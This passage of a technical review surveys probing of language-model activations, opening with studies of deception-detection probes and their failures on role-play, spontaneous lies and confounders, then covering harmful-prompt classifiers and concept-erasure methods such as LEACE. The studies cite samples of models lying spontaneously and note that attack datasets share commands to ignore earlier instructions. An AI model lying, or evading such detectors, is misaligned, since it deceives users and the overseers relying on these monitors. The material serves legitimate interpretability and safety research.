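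Other confounders probably remain. In Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on all three special tests but only 0.171 when both answers followed the character prompt. So a probe can pass a test for every confounder researchers have thought of and still fail.

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, instead tested two deception probes for false alarms on statements that are untrue but not meant to deceive anyone. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had built the probes for Llama-3.3-70B in 2025, training one on instructions to be honest or dishonest and the other on role-play. In one test, the model plays an actor rehearsing a scene and recites the line "My grandmother had urgent surgery last week." Both probes wrongly flagged 87–100% of such recitals, sarcastic statements and answers in a game of "wrong answers only" as deceptive.

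The probes flagged fewer than 36% of cases in which the model translated or paraphrased a deceptive line. A translation contains the same false content as a recital, so the probes can't be responding to that content alone. With a medieval peasant's mistaken beliefs, the role-play probe raised false alarms 96% of the time and the other probe only 4%, which shows that a probe's training data strongly affect its errors.

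The two studies label similar cases in opposite ways. Von Klinski and colleagues hold that a detector should flag a false claim made in character because it could mislead a user, whereas Gupta and colleagues count flagging it as an error because the model is openly playing a part. No probe can satisfy both definitions. Researchers therefore have to choose whether to detect false statements, contradictions of the model's usual answers, or attempts to mislead before they conclude that a probe has learned the wrong property. Lampinen and colleagues found that truth directions reversed during long role-play conversations, which raises the same question.

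### Instructed and spontaneous lies

Many deception datasets contain lies that a prompt instructed the model to tell. The instruction is then a confounder, because it is present whenever the model lies. In practice, a detector would mostly need to find lies the model tells without being instructed to.

In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) compared the detection of instructed and spontaneous lies in Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. They trained a detector on pairs of honest and deceptive replies to the same prompt, then measured how often it gave the deceptive reply in a new pair the higher score. The detector was nearly perfect on instructed lies but at or close to chance on spontaneous ones, in both models and with two kinds of training data.

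There were few spontaneous lies, and some were barely deceptive. In one example, an AI system had to report on food deliveries to a refugee shelter after a delivery had fallen 40% short. The reply labeled deceptive claimed that the program was meeting 82% of its commitments, but it also disclosed the shortfall. The detector gave this reply a 16% probability of being a lie and the honest one 20%. In another pair, both replies admitted that explosive devices had passed through a checkpoint. The poor result may therefore partly reflect unclear labels as well as a difference between instructed and spontaneous deception.

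The detectors also raised more false alarms when they were tested on a different dataset from the one they were trained on. With the threshold set to catch 90% of lies, detectors trained and tested on the same dataset wrongly flagged fewer than 3% of honest replies in models with more than a billion parameters. In Qwen models, detectors trained on a different dataset wrongly flagged more than 30% of honest replies.

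*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) found a smaller gap in Llama-3.1-70B. Luikham used GPT-5 mini to generate prompts that either told the model to lie or only gave it a reason to. Another language model judged which of the uninstructed replies were deceptive.

| Training data | Accuracy on instructed lies | Accuracy on spontaneous lies |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed lies | 100% | 89% |
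| Spontaneous lies | 98% | 93% |

Probes transferred better from spontaneous to instructed lies than the other way round. The spontaneous examples contain no instruction to lie, so a probe trained on them can't use one as a shortcut. Luikham also suggests that spontaneous deception leaves subtler traces, and that a probe trained on these easily detects more obvious ones. The directions for the two kinds of lie were similar but far from identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.52 for invented claims and 0.44 for omissions, compared with about 0.01 for random directions.

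The 89% comes from the most favourable choice of token positions. Another classifier, trained only on instructed examples to distinguish honest replies, inventions and omissions, did much worse. It recognised 16% of spontaneous inventions and 39% of omissions, while classifying over 99% of honest replies correctly. The size of the gap evidently depends on how researchers produce the lies and which tokens they use, but in both studies classifiers trained on instructed lies did worse on spontaneous ones.

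### Probes that withstand misleading wording

Not all probes depend this heavily on surface features. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict what a model needs in order to fulfil a request. They defined eight classes from three yes/no properties: whether the request requires outside information, whether it requires processing such as arithmetic, and whether fulfilling it changes something, for example by making a booking.

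The 1,600 training requests were balanced across the classes. Half came from sets in which the same situation appeared once in each class, so the topic didn't predict the label within those sets. In the four models tested, the probes classified all three properties correctly for 93–95% of new requests. The best text-only baseline reached 86%, so most of these requests could be classified from their wording alone.

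The researchers then wrote 220 requests with misleading wording. One mentions a report called "Current Stock" that lists 44 USB-C cables, then asks how many cables the report lists. The request contains the answer, but the words "current stock" suggest that the model has to look something up. The table shows the accuracy for the property that each request was designed to disguise, using Llama 3.1 8B. The baselines used counts of words and word pairs, similar counts that also included short sequences of letters, and the output of a separate model that represents whole sentences.

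| Property | Word counts | Best text baseline | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside information | 61% | 65% | 73% |
| Processing | 44% | 56% | 67% |
| Changes something | 79% | 79% | 97% |

The probes beat word counts by 12 to 23 points, and the best baseline for each property by 8 to 18. Across the four models, the probes got all three properties right 20 to 24 points more often than the best baseline. This is good evidence that the probes use more than the wording, because if they relied only on wording, the misleading words would have lowered their accuracy to the baselines' level.

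But the wording still affected the probes. For Llama, accuracy on all three properties together fell from 94% on ordinary requests to 60% on misleading ones. The best result was also for "changes something", the property closest to wording, which the researchers defined by the literal verbs in the request. These probes seem to combine relevant information with surface cues, and accuracy on ordinary data alone doesn't measure how much they rely on each.

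Changing the prompt can also help a probe generalise. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) added an instruction after the user's message telling the model to classify the message as malicious or benign, then trained a probe on the activation at the end of the instruction. The instruction also gives every prompt the same ending, which has the advantages described earlier.

They tested the method on 13 collections of attacks and ordinary chat, each time training on 12 and testing on the one left out. This is a stricter version of the test with held-out datasets, because every collection is held out once. The table shows the average change in AUROC, in points out of 100, compared with adding nothing.

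| Text added after the message | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant fact | −0.1 | +0.1 | +1.3 |
| Request to read the message carefully | −0.4 | +0.8 | +0.6 |
| Classify as A or B, with no meaning given | +3.6 | +1.2 | +2.7 |
| Classify as malicious or benign | +3.8 | +0.6 | +3.2 |

The instruction to classify helped in 22 of 27 combinations of model and dataset, mostly where the original probe was weak. Its effect on Qwen was small, partly because the probe was already close to the maximum. For Llama, the AUROC rose by about ten points on two datasets.

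The labels A and B worked about as well as "malicious" and "benign", so the improvement in ranking can't depend on naming the property. The real labels did help, however, when the researchers allowed very few false alarms. David and Fomin suggest that asking the model to classify messages makes the differences between harmful and harmless ones align more closely across datasets. In Gemma, the average AUROC for transfer between sources rose from 0.74 to 0.93.

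Better transfer makes it less likely that a probe relies on the peculiarities of one dataset, but all the attack collections could still share a confounder, such as commands to ignore earlier instructions. So David and Fomin don't claim that their probe detects harmfulness itself. Testing whether it does would require harmless messages with the same phrasing as the attacks, like the cleaned prompts Wang and colleagues used.

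## Removing nuisance variation and what is lost with it

An analyst who suspects that a nuisance factor dominates the activations can try to remove it before clustering them or training a probe. Some methods need no labels, while others need labels for the target categories or the nuisance factor. Temporal Feature Analysis, described earlier, uses the order of the tokens instead of labels. All of these methods can remove part of the target property if it is correlated with the nuisance factor.

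### Removing the largest components

The simplest method subtracts the mean μ and deletes the first k principal components u₁ to uₖ, each of unit length:

x′ = (x − μ) − Σᵢ (uᵢ · (x − μ)) uᵢ

Mu and Viswanath's all-but-the-top works this way. It removes all variance along the deleted directions, but those directions may not represent a nuisance factor. In the balanced two-axis example, deleting one component removes language and leaves the task. If the task were the larger factor, the same step would remove it instead.

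Kaneko and Bollegala (2020), in *Autoencoding Improves Pre-trained Word Embeddings*, argue that analysts should keep the largest components. They prove that keeping them minimises the reconstruction error, but a small error doesn't make the vectors more useful. Their stronger objection is practical, because the top components of word vectors encode word frequency, which helps a search engine tell words like "the" from words that carry content.

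"Autoencoding Improves Pre-trained Word Embeddings" trained an autoencoder on word vectors and used its hidden layer as the new vectors, instead of deleting the top principal components as all-but-the-top does. For GloVe, this raised the correlation with human similarity ratings on one test set from 0.61 to 0.66, while all-but-the-top raised it to 0.62. Neither method helped word2vec on that set. The hidden layer had as many units as the original vectors had coordinates, so the autoencoder didn't have to discard anything. By the paper's measure, the new vectors were also spread much more evenly over all directions than the originals. The gain may therefore come from shrinking the dominant directions without deleting them.

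### Whitening

Whitening shrinks large directions and stretches small ones until the variance is 1 in every direction:

z = Σ^(−1/2) (x − μ)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix. The formula rotates the data onto the principal components, divides each by its standard deviation, and rotates back. This version, ZCA whitening, changes the vectors less on average than any other way of whitening them.

Whitening is reversible, so it loses no information, but it also doesn't remove the nuisance factor. In the two-axis example, it has the same effect as dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation, so k-means still splits the texts by language. All directions now have equal variance, so PCA can no longer rank them, and directions that were almost entirely noise count as much as any other.

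*Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (Ono, Ross and Saiki, 2026) tested how whitening affects measurements of word associations. A typical test uses cosine similarity to measure whether flowers are closer than insects to pleasant words, relative to unpleasant ones. The paper ran ten such tests on seven models. Of the 70 results, 12 lost statistical significance after whitening, 10 gained it, and the other 48 did neither.

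| Model | Association tested | Effect before | Effect after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Musical instruments pleasant, weapons unpleasant | −0.87 | 1.05 |
| GPT-2 | Mental illness temporary, physical illness permanent | −0.01 | 1.55 |
| GloVe | European-American names pleasant, African-American names unpleasant | 0.95 | 0.24 |
| RoBERTa, trained for sentence similarity | Musical instruments pleasant, weapons unpleasant | 1.47 | 0.15 |

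In GPT-2, whitening reduced the average cosine similarity of random vectors from 0.997 to 0.001 and raised the correlation with human ratings of word similarity from 0.26 to 0.62 on one test set. The association between weapons and unpleasantness, which is well established in people, appeared only after whitening.

But in the RoBERTa variant, the same association almost disappeared. In word2vec, random vectors had an average similarity of only 0.06, so there was little to correct, yet three of the ten tests lost significance after the correction. BERT's scores improved for words but fell from 0.63 to 0.58 for sentences. A changed result therefore shows that the measured association depends on how the directions are scaled, but it doesn't show which measurement is right.

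### Centring by group

If the analyst knows each text's language, the next option is to centre by language, x′ = x − m(g), where m(g) is the mean activation for language g. This gives all languages the same mean. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved that equal means are necessary and sufficient for linear guardedness, which means that no linear classifier trained in the usual way can predict the language better than a constant guess.

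The usual training losses are convex, so the average loss over several predictions is at least as large as the loss of the average prediction. A linear classifier's average prediction for a group equals its prediction at the group's mean. If all groups have the same mean, the classifier's average loss therefore can't be lower than if it gave every text the prediction at that mean.

The guarantee covers the loss, but a threshold can still partly separate the languages. Suppose three quarters of the English texts lie at +1 on some axis and the rest at −3, and that French is the mirror image. Both means are zero, yet a threshold at zero correctly identifies the language of 75% of texts. The guarantee also holds only for the data used to compute the means. On new texts the means differ slightly, and this difference grows with the number of coordinates relative to the number of examples.

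### Linear discriminant analysis and word length

Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) needs labels for the target categories but none for the nuisance factor. It looks for directions v that maximise

(vᵀ B v) / (vᵀ S v)

where B is the covariance between the category means and S is the covariance within categories. In the balanced two-axis example with task labels, the ratio is 1/1 for axis 2 and 0/101 for axis 1, so LDA keeps only axis 2. It suppresses any factor that varies within the categories, even one that the analyst has never thought of. But it keeps factors that are correlated with the categories, and with fewer examples than coordinates it can separate even random labels perfectly.

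*The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud et al., 2025) used LDA to look for parallelograms between concepts. Four concepts form a parallelogram if the step from "man" to "woman" is the same vector as the step from "king" to "queen", and a trapezoid if the two steps are parallel but differ in length. The paper first searched the SAE latents of Gemma-2-2B for these shapes and found mostly noise.

In the model's early activations for pairs of related words, the first principal component mainly represented word length. From "Austria" to "Vienna" the number of letters falls by one, while from "Switzerland" to "Bern" it falls by seven. This difference makes the two steps point in different directions, even if the step from country to capital is otherwise the same.

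After the researchers projected the activations onto the LDA directions, the parallelograms and trapezoids became much clearer, and the steps formed tight clusters by relation, such as country to capital. LDA selects directions that make the labelled clusters tight, so some improvement is inevitable on the word pairs used to choose them. A test on other word pairs would be stronger. The researchers also used activations rather than SAE latents, so the result only suggests why the search among SAE latents failed.

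### Linear erasure

Centring requires the language label of every new text. LEACE, the method that Belrose and colleagues introduced, needs labels only once, for fitting. For two groups whose means differ by δ, their formula simplifies to

r(x) = x − [δᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) / δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ] · δ

The fraction in brackets estimates from the activation itself how far the text lies towards one group. Apart from a constant factor, its numerator is the score LDA would use to tell the groups apart. LEACE multiplies δ by this fraction and subtracts the result from the activation. With n groups, it removes at most n − 1 directions.

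This makes the group means equal on the fitting data while changing the activations as little on average as any linear map with an added constant can. *MidSteer* (2026) shows that the simpler method of deleting each activation's component along δ is equivalent when the data are already whitened. When the data are not whitened, deletion still makes the means equal but changes the activations more than necessary.

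Punglia and colleagues note that an edit that removes only part of a component is reversible, so in principle a probe can still separate the groups as well as before. In their experiments, language was still decodable even after complete removal of directions taken from a different dataset.

### Erasing source and language from documents

*The Medium Is Not the Message* (Fan, Sachan and colleagues, 2025) tested LEACE on document embeddings from ten embedding models, using two kinds of task. A document embedding is a single vector from a model trained to place similar texts close together.

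To test clustering, they combined newspaper articles, summaries of US congressional bills and executive orders, all labelled from the same set of 21 policy topics. They ran k-means and compared the clusters with the topics using the adjusted Rand index. To test search, they used pairs of texts about the same event, including summaries of US Supreme Court cases from different websites and Swiss court decisions in German, French and Italian. They measured how often a text's closest neighbour was its counterpart.

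| Texts | Erased | Measure | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bills and newspapers | Source | Rand index | GIST-small | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Orders and newspapers | Source | Rand index | E5-small | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| All three sources | Source | Rand index | MiniLM | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| US cases, Oyez and Wikipedia | Source | Counterpart found | E5-small | 40% | 75% |
| Swiss cases, German and Italian | Language | Counterpart found | E5-large | 18% | 83% |
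| Swiss cases, French and Italian | Language | Counterpart found | E5-large | 83% | 98% |

Erasure helped most where the nuisance factor was largest. Across the search datasets, the improvement correlated at 0.79 with the first principal component's share of the variance. In the German and French court summaries, that component separated the two languages almost perfectly. Deleting principal components also helped, but less consistently, and it clearly harmed performance on general benchmarks.

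LEACE did no such harm, even when fitted on one dataset and applied to others. This is less surprising given that, with two sources, it removes only one of several hundred directions. The Swiss data are also an ideal case. The summaries exist in all three languages, so language is almost unrelated to content.

Erasure did not help with English news from dozens of outlets, many of which contributed only a few articles. The clusters still matched the topics poorly in every setting, with the index at 0.33 or below. Removing the largest nuisance factor thus made the topics easier to find but did not make them the main structure in the data.

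### Non-linear traces

Two groups with the same mean can still differ in other ways. If English texts vary twice as much as French ones along some axis, a classifier that squares the coordinate can partly tell them apart.

He, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much of an attribute survives erasure in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, using image models and 85 pairs of facial attributes. They erased one attribute of each pair with LEACE, then trained classifiers to predict it. On the data used to fit LEACE, a linear probe had an AUROC of exactly 0.5, which is chance. On new images, linear classifiers reached about 0.54 to 0.55, but small neural networks reached 0.86 to 0.90. The figures may differ for language models, but *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) also reports that attributes such as gender can be recovered from text representations after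 linear erasure.

In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) try to remove these traces too. Their best variant first applies LEACE, then deletes two directions along which the groups' covariances differ most. It then trains a small neural network to detect the property and moves each activation to make detection harder. Every few rounds it trains a new network, because the old one may miss what remains.

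The method allows only movements along directions in which nearby natural activations vary, because other edits could damage other information. In tests that included 13 language models, it outperformed earlier non-linear methods when all were held to the same limit on damage to other properties. Such tests cannot rule out that a better classifier would still detect the removed information. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that protecting against every non-linear classifier without destroying other information is infeasible unless one knows in detail how the data were generated.

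Linear erasure may often be enough for clustering, because the difference between group means usually causes most of the distortion. Before claiming that a property is gone, an analyst needs to test non-linear classifiers as well.

### When erasure destroys the signal

Centring by language also removes part of the task signal if language and task are correlated. Suppose again that 95% of arithmetic prompts are in English and 95% of summaries are in French. English prompts then average +0.9 on axis 2 and French ones −0.9, and centring subtracts these averages along with the shift on axis 1.

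| Prompts | Share | Axis 2 before | Axis 2 after centring |
|---|---|---|---|
| English arithmetic | 47.5% | +1 | +0.1 |
| English summaries | 2.5% | −1 | −1.9 |
| French arithmetic | 2.5% | +1 | +1.9 |
| French summaries | 47.5% | −1 | −0.1 |

Arithmetic prompts now average 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 1.9 = 0.19 and summary prompts average −0.19, so the gap between the tasks shrinks from 2 to 0.38. A threshold at zero would correctly identify the task for only 56% of these prompts, compared with 84% before. LEACE and deleting the first principal component also leave a gap of about 0.38, because both remove nearly the same direction.

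Centring also adds information about language to axis 2. Among arithmetic prompts, the axis originally contained none, but English and French are now 1.8 units apart on it. He et al. proved that this problem is unavoidable. Suppose the two languages have the same mean within each task, a for arithmetic and b for summaries. The overall language means are then 0.95a + 0.05b and 0.05a + 0.95b, which differ by 0.9(a − b). They are equal only if a = b, which means no linear difference between the tasks remains.

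This drawback appeared in a study of 19,237 chest X-rays. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the property to erase was the presence of a chest tube, which doctors use to treat the condition. A collapsed lung was visible in 88% of images with a tube and 11% of those without. The table shows AUROCs.

| Prediction | Original | LEACE | LEACE within each diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear probe | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
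| Collapsed lung, neural network | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Tube, among images with the same diagnosis | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.77 |

LEACE hid much of the diagnosis from linear probes, though a neural network could still recover it. The variant in the last column removes only the difference between patients with and without tubes who share a diagnosis. It hid the tubes about as well as LEACE did and lost far less of the diagnosis.

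In the two-axis example, the same approach would remove only axis 1 and leave the tasks 2 units apart. Language would remain partly predictable, but only because it is correlated with the task. The method needs enough examples of every combination, and only 170 of the X-rays showed a tube without a collapsed lung. For the facial attributes, most of which were weakly correlated, the method's overall advantage was not statistically significant.

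SPLICE, from Holsteg, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, equalises the nuisance means while keeping the difference between the task means at its original size. In the example, it would preserve the gap of 2 but magnify the noise to match, so a retrained probe would do no better than after LEACE. The paper proves that any two projections that delete the same directions lead to equal performance from a retrained probe, provided the probe is trained without regularisation (a penalty on large weights).

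SPLICE can still help when nobody retrains the later parts of the model. In a test on Llama 2 7B, the aim was to erase gender stereotypes about professions from the last layer while keeping factual gender, as in "waitress". Before erasure, a one-unit increase in factual maleness multiplied the odds of "he" over "she" by 15.7. This factor fell to 12.1 after LEACE but rose to 24.3 after SPLICE, so SPLICE strengthened the factual signal instead of just preserving it.

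Removing the direction given by a probe's weights is even riskier. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) trained text classifiers that did not use a certain concept. A probe for this concept performed at chance when the concept was independent of the classifier's task, but its accuracy rose as the concept and task became more correlated, because the probe detected the task instead. Removing the probe's direction would then remove information about the task.

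If every arithmetic prompt is in English and every summarisation prompt is in French, no linear method can separate language from task. The two language groups contain the same texts as the two task groups, so giving the two languages the same mean activation also gives the two tasks the same mean. SPLICE has no solution, and erasing language within each task is impossible because no task includes both languages. This is the perfect aliasing described earlier, so more complicated methods face the same problem. The analyst needs other data, such as arithmetic prompts in French, or a language direction estimated from texts unrelated to these tasks.

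### Balanced data and matched pairs

Balancing the data prevents this loss. It doesn't stop PCA from finding language first, however, so it works best together with centring or erasure.

When some combinations are rare, the analyst can give them more weight. With 95% agreement, each French arithmetic prompt would need a weight of 10 and each English one a weight of about 0.5. This restores the balance, but a mean estimated from 1,000 weighted prompts is then only about as precise as one from 190 equally weighted prompts, because half the total weight falls on the 50 rare ones.

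Subtracting one activation in a matched pair from the other cancels any shift that both share, even if nobody has labelled its cause, whereas LEACE can remove only what the analyst has labelled. Subtraction doesn't cancel interactions between factors, such as a task difference that is larger in English than in French. Matched pairs are also impossible where changing the task necessarily changes the length or format. Erasure is then useful for any factor the design could not balance, provided that the factor isn't perfectly correlated with the task.

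### Testing whether the model uses what was removed

Erasing a direction from saved activations changes only the analysis, not the model's behavior. But if the model uses that direction, the cleaned activations omit part of its computation. This would happen, for example, if researchers erased the character count that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to decide when to break lines. Researchers can test whether a model uses a direction by removing it while the model is running and measuring what changes.

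Belrose and colleagues erased the linear information about parts of speech from the input to every layer. They did this one layer at a time because each edit changes the activations in later layers. The table shows the prediction error in bits per byte of text, where lower is better.

| Removed | LLaMA-7B | Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Equally many random directions | 0.69 | 0.66 |
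| Parts of speech, LEACE | 1.73 | 3.57 |
| Parts of speech, simpler erasure method | 3.24 | 4.17 |
| For comparison: predictions from token frequency alone | 2.90 | 2.66 |

The models depend on the erased directions, but the size of the effect is hard to interpret. The simpler method, which ignores correlations between coordinates, would have made parts of speech look far more important in LLaMA-7B than LEACE did. Even after LEACE, Pythia-6.9B predicted worse than a baseline that uses only token frequencies. Losing grammatical information alone shouldn't make a model that bad, so the edit probably disrupted other computations.

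Deleting random directions is also a lenient control, because a few random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space contain hardly any of the variance, whereas part-of-speech directions may contain much more. Deleting other high-variance directions, such as the principal components that Punglia and colleagues used as a control, would be fairer.

An intervention is most convincing when its effect is specific, as it was for the character count. Probe accuracy cannot replace such a test. When Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from one layer of BERT at a time, the effect was largest in layer 11, although linear probes detect parts of speech best in earlier layers.
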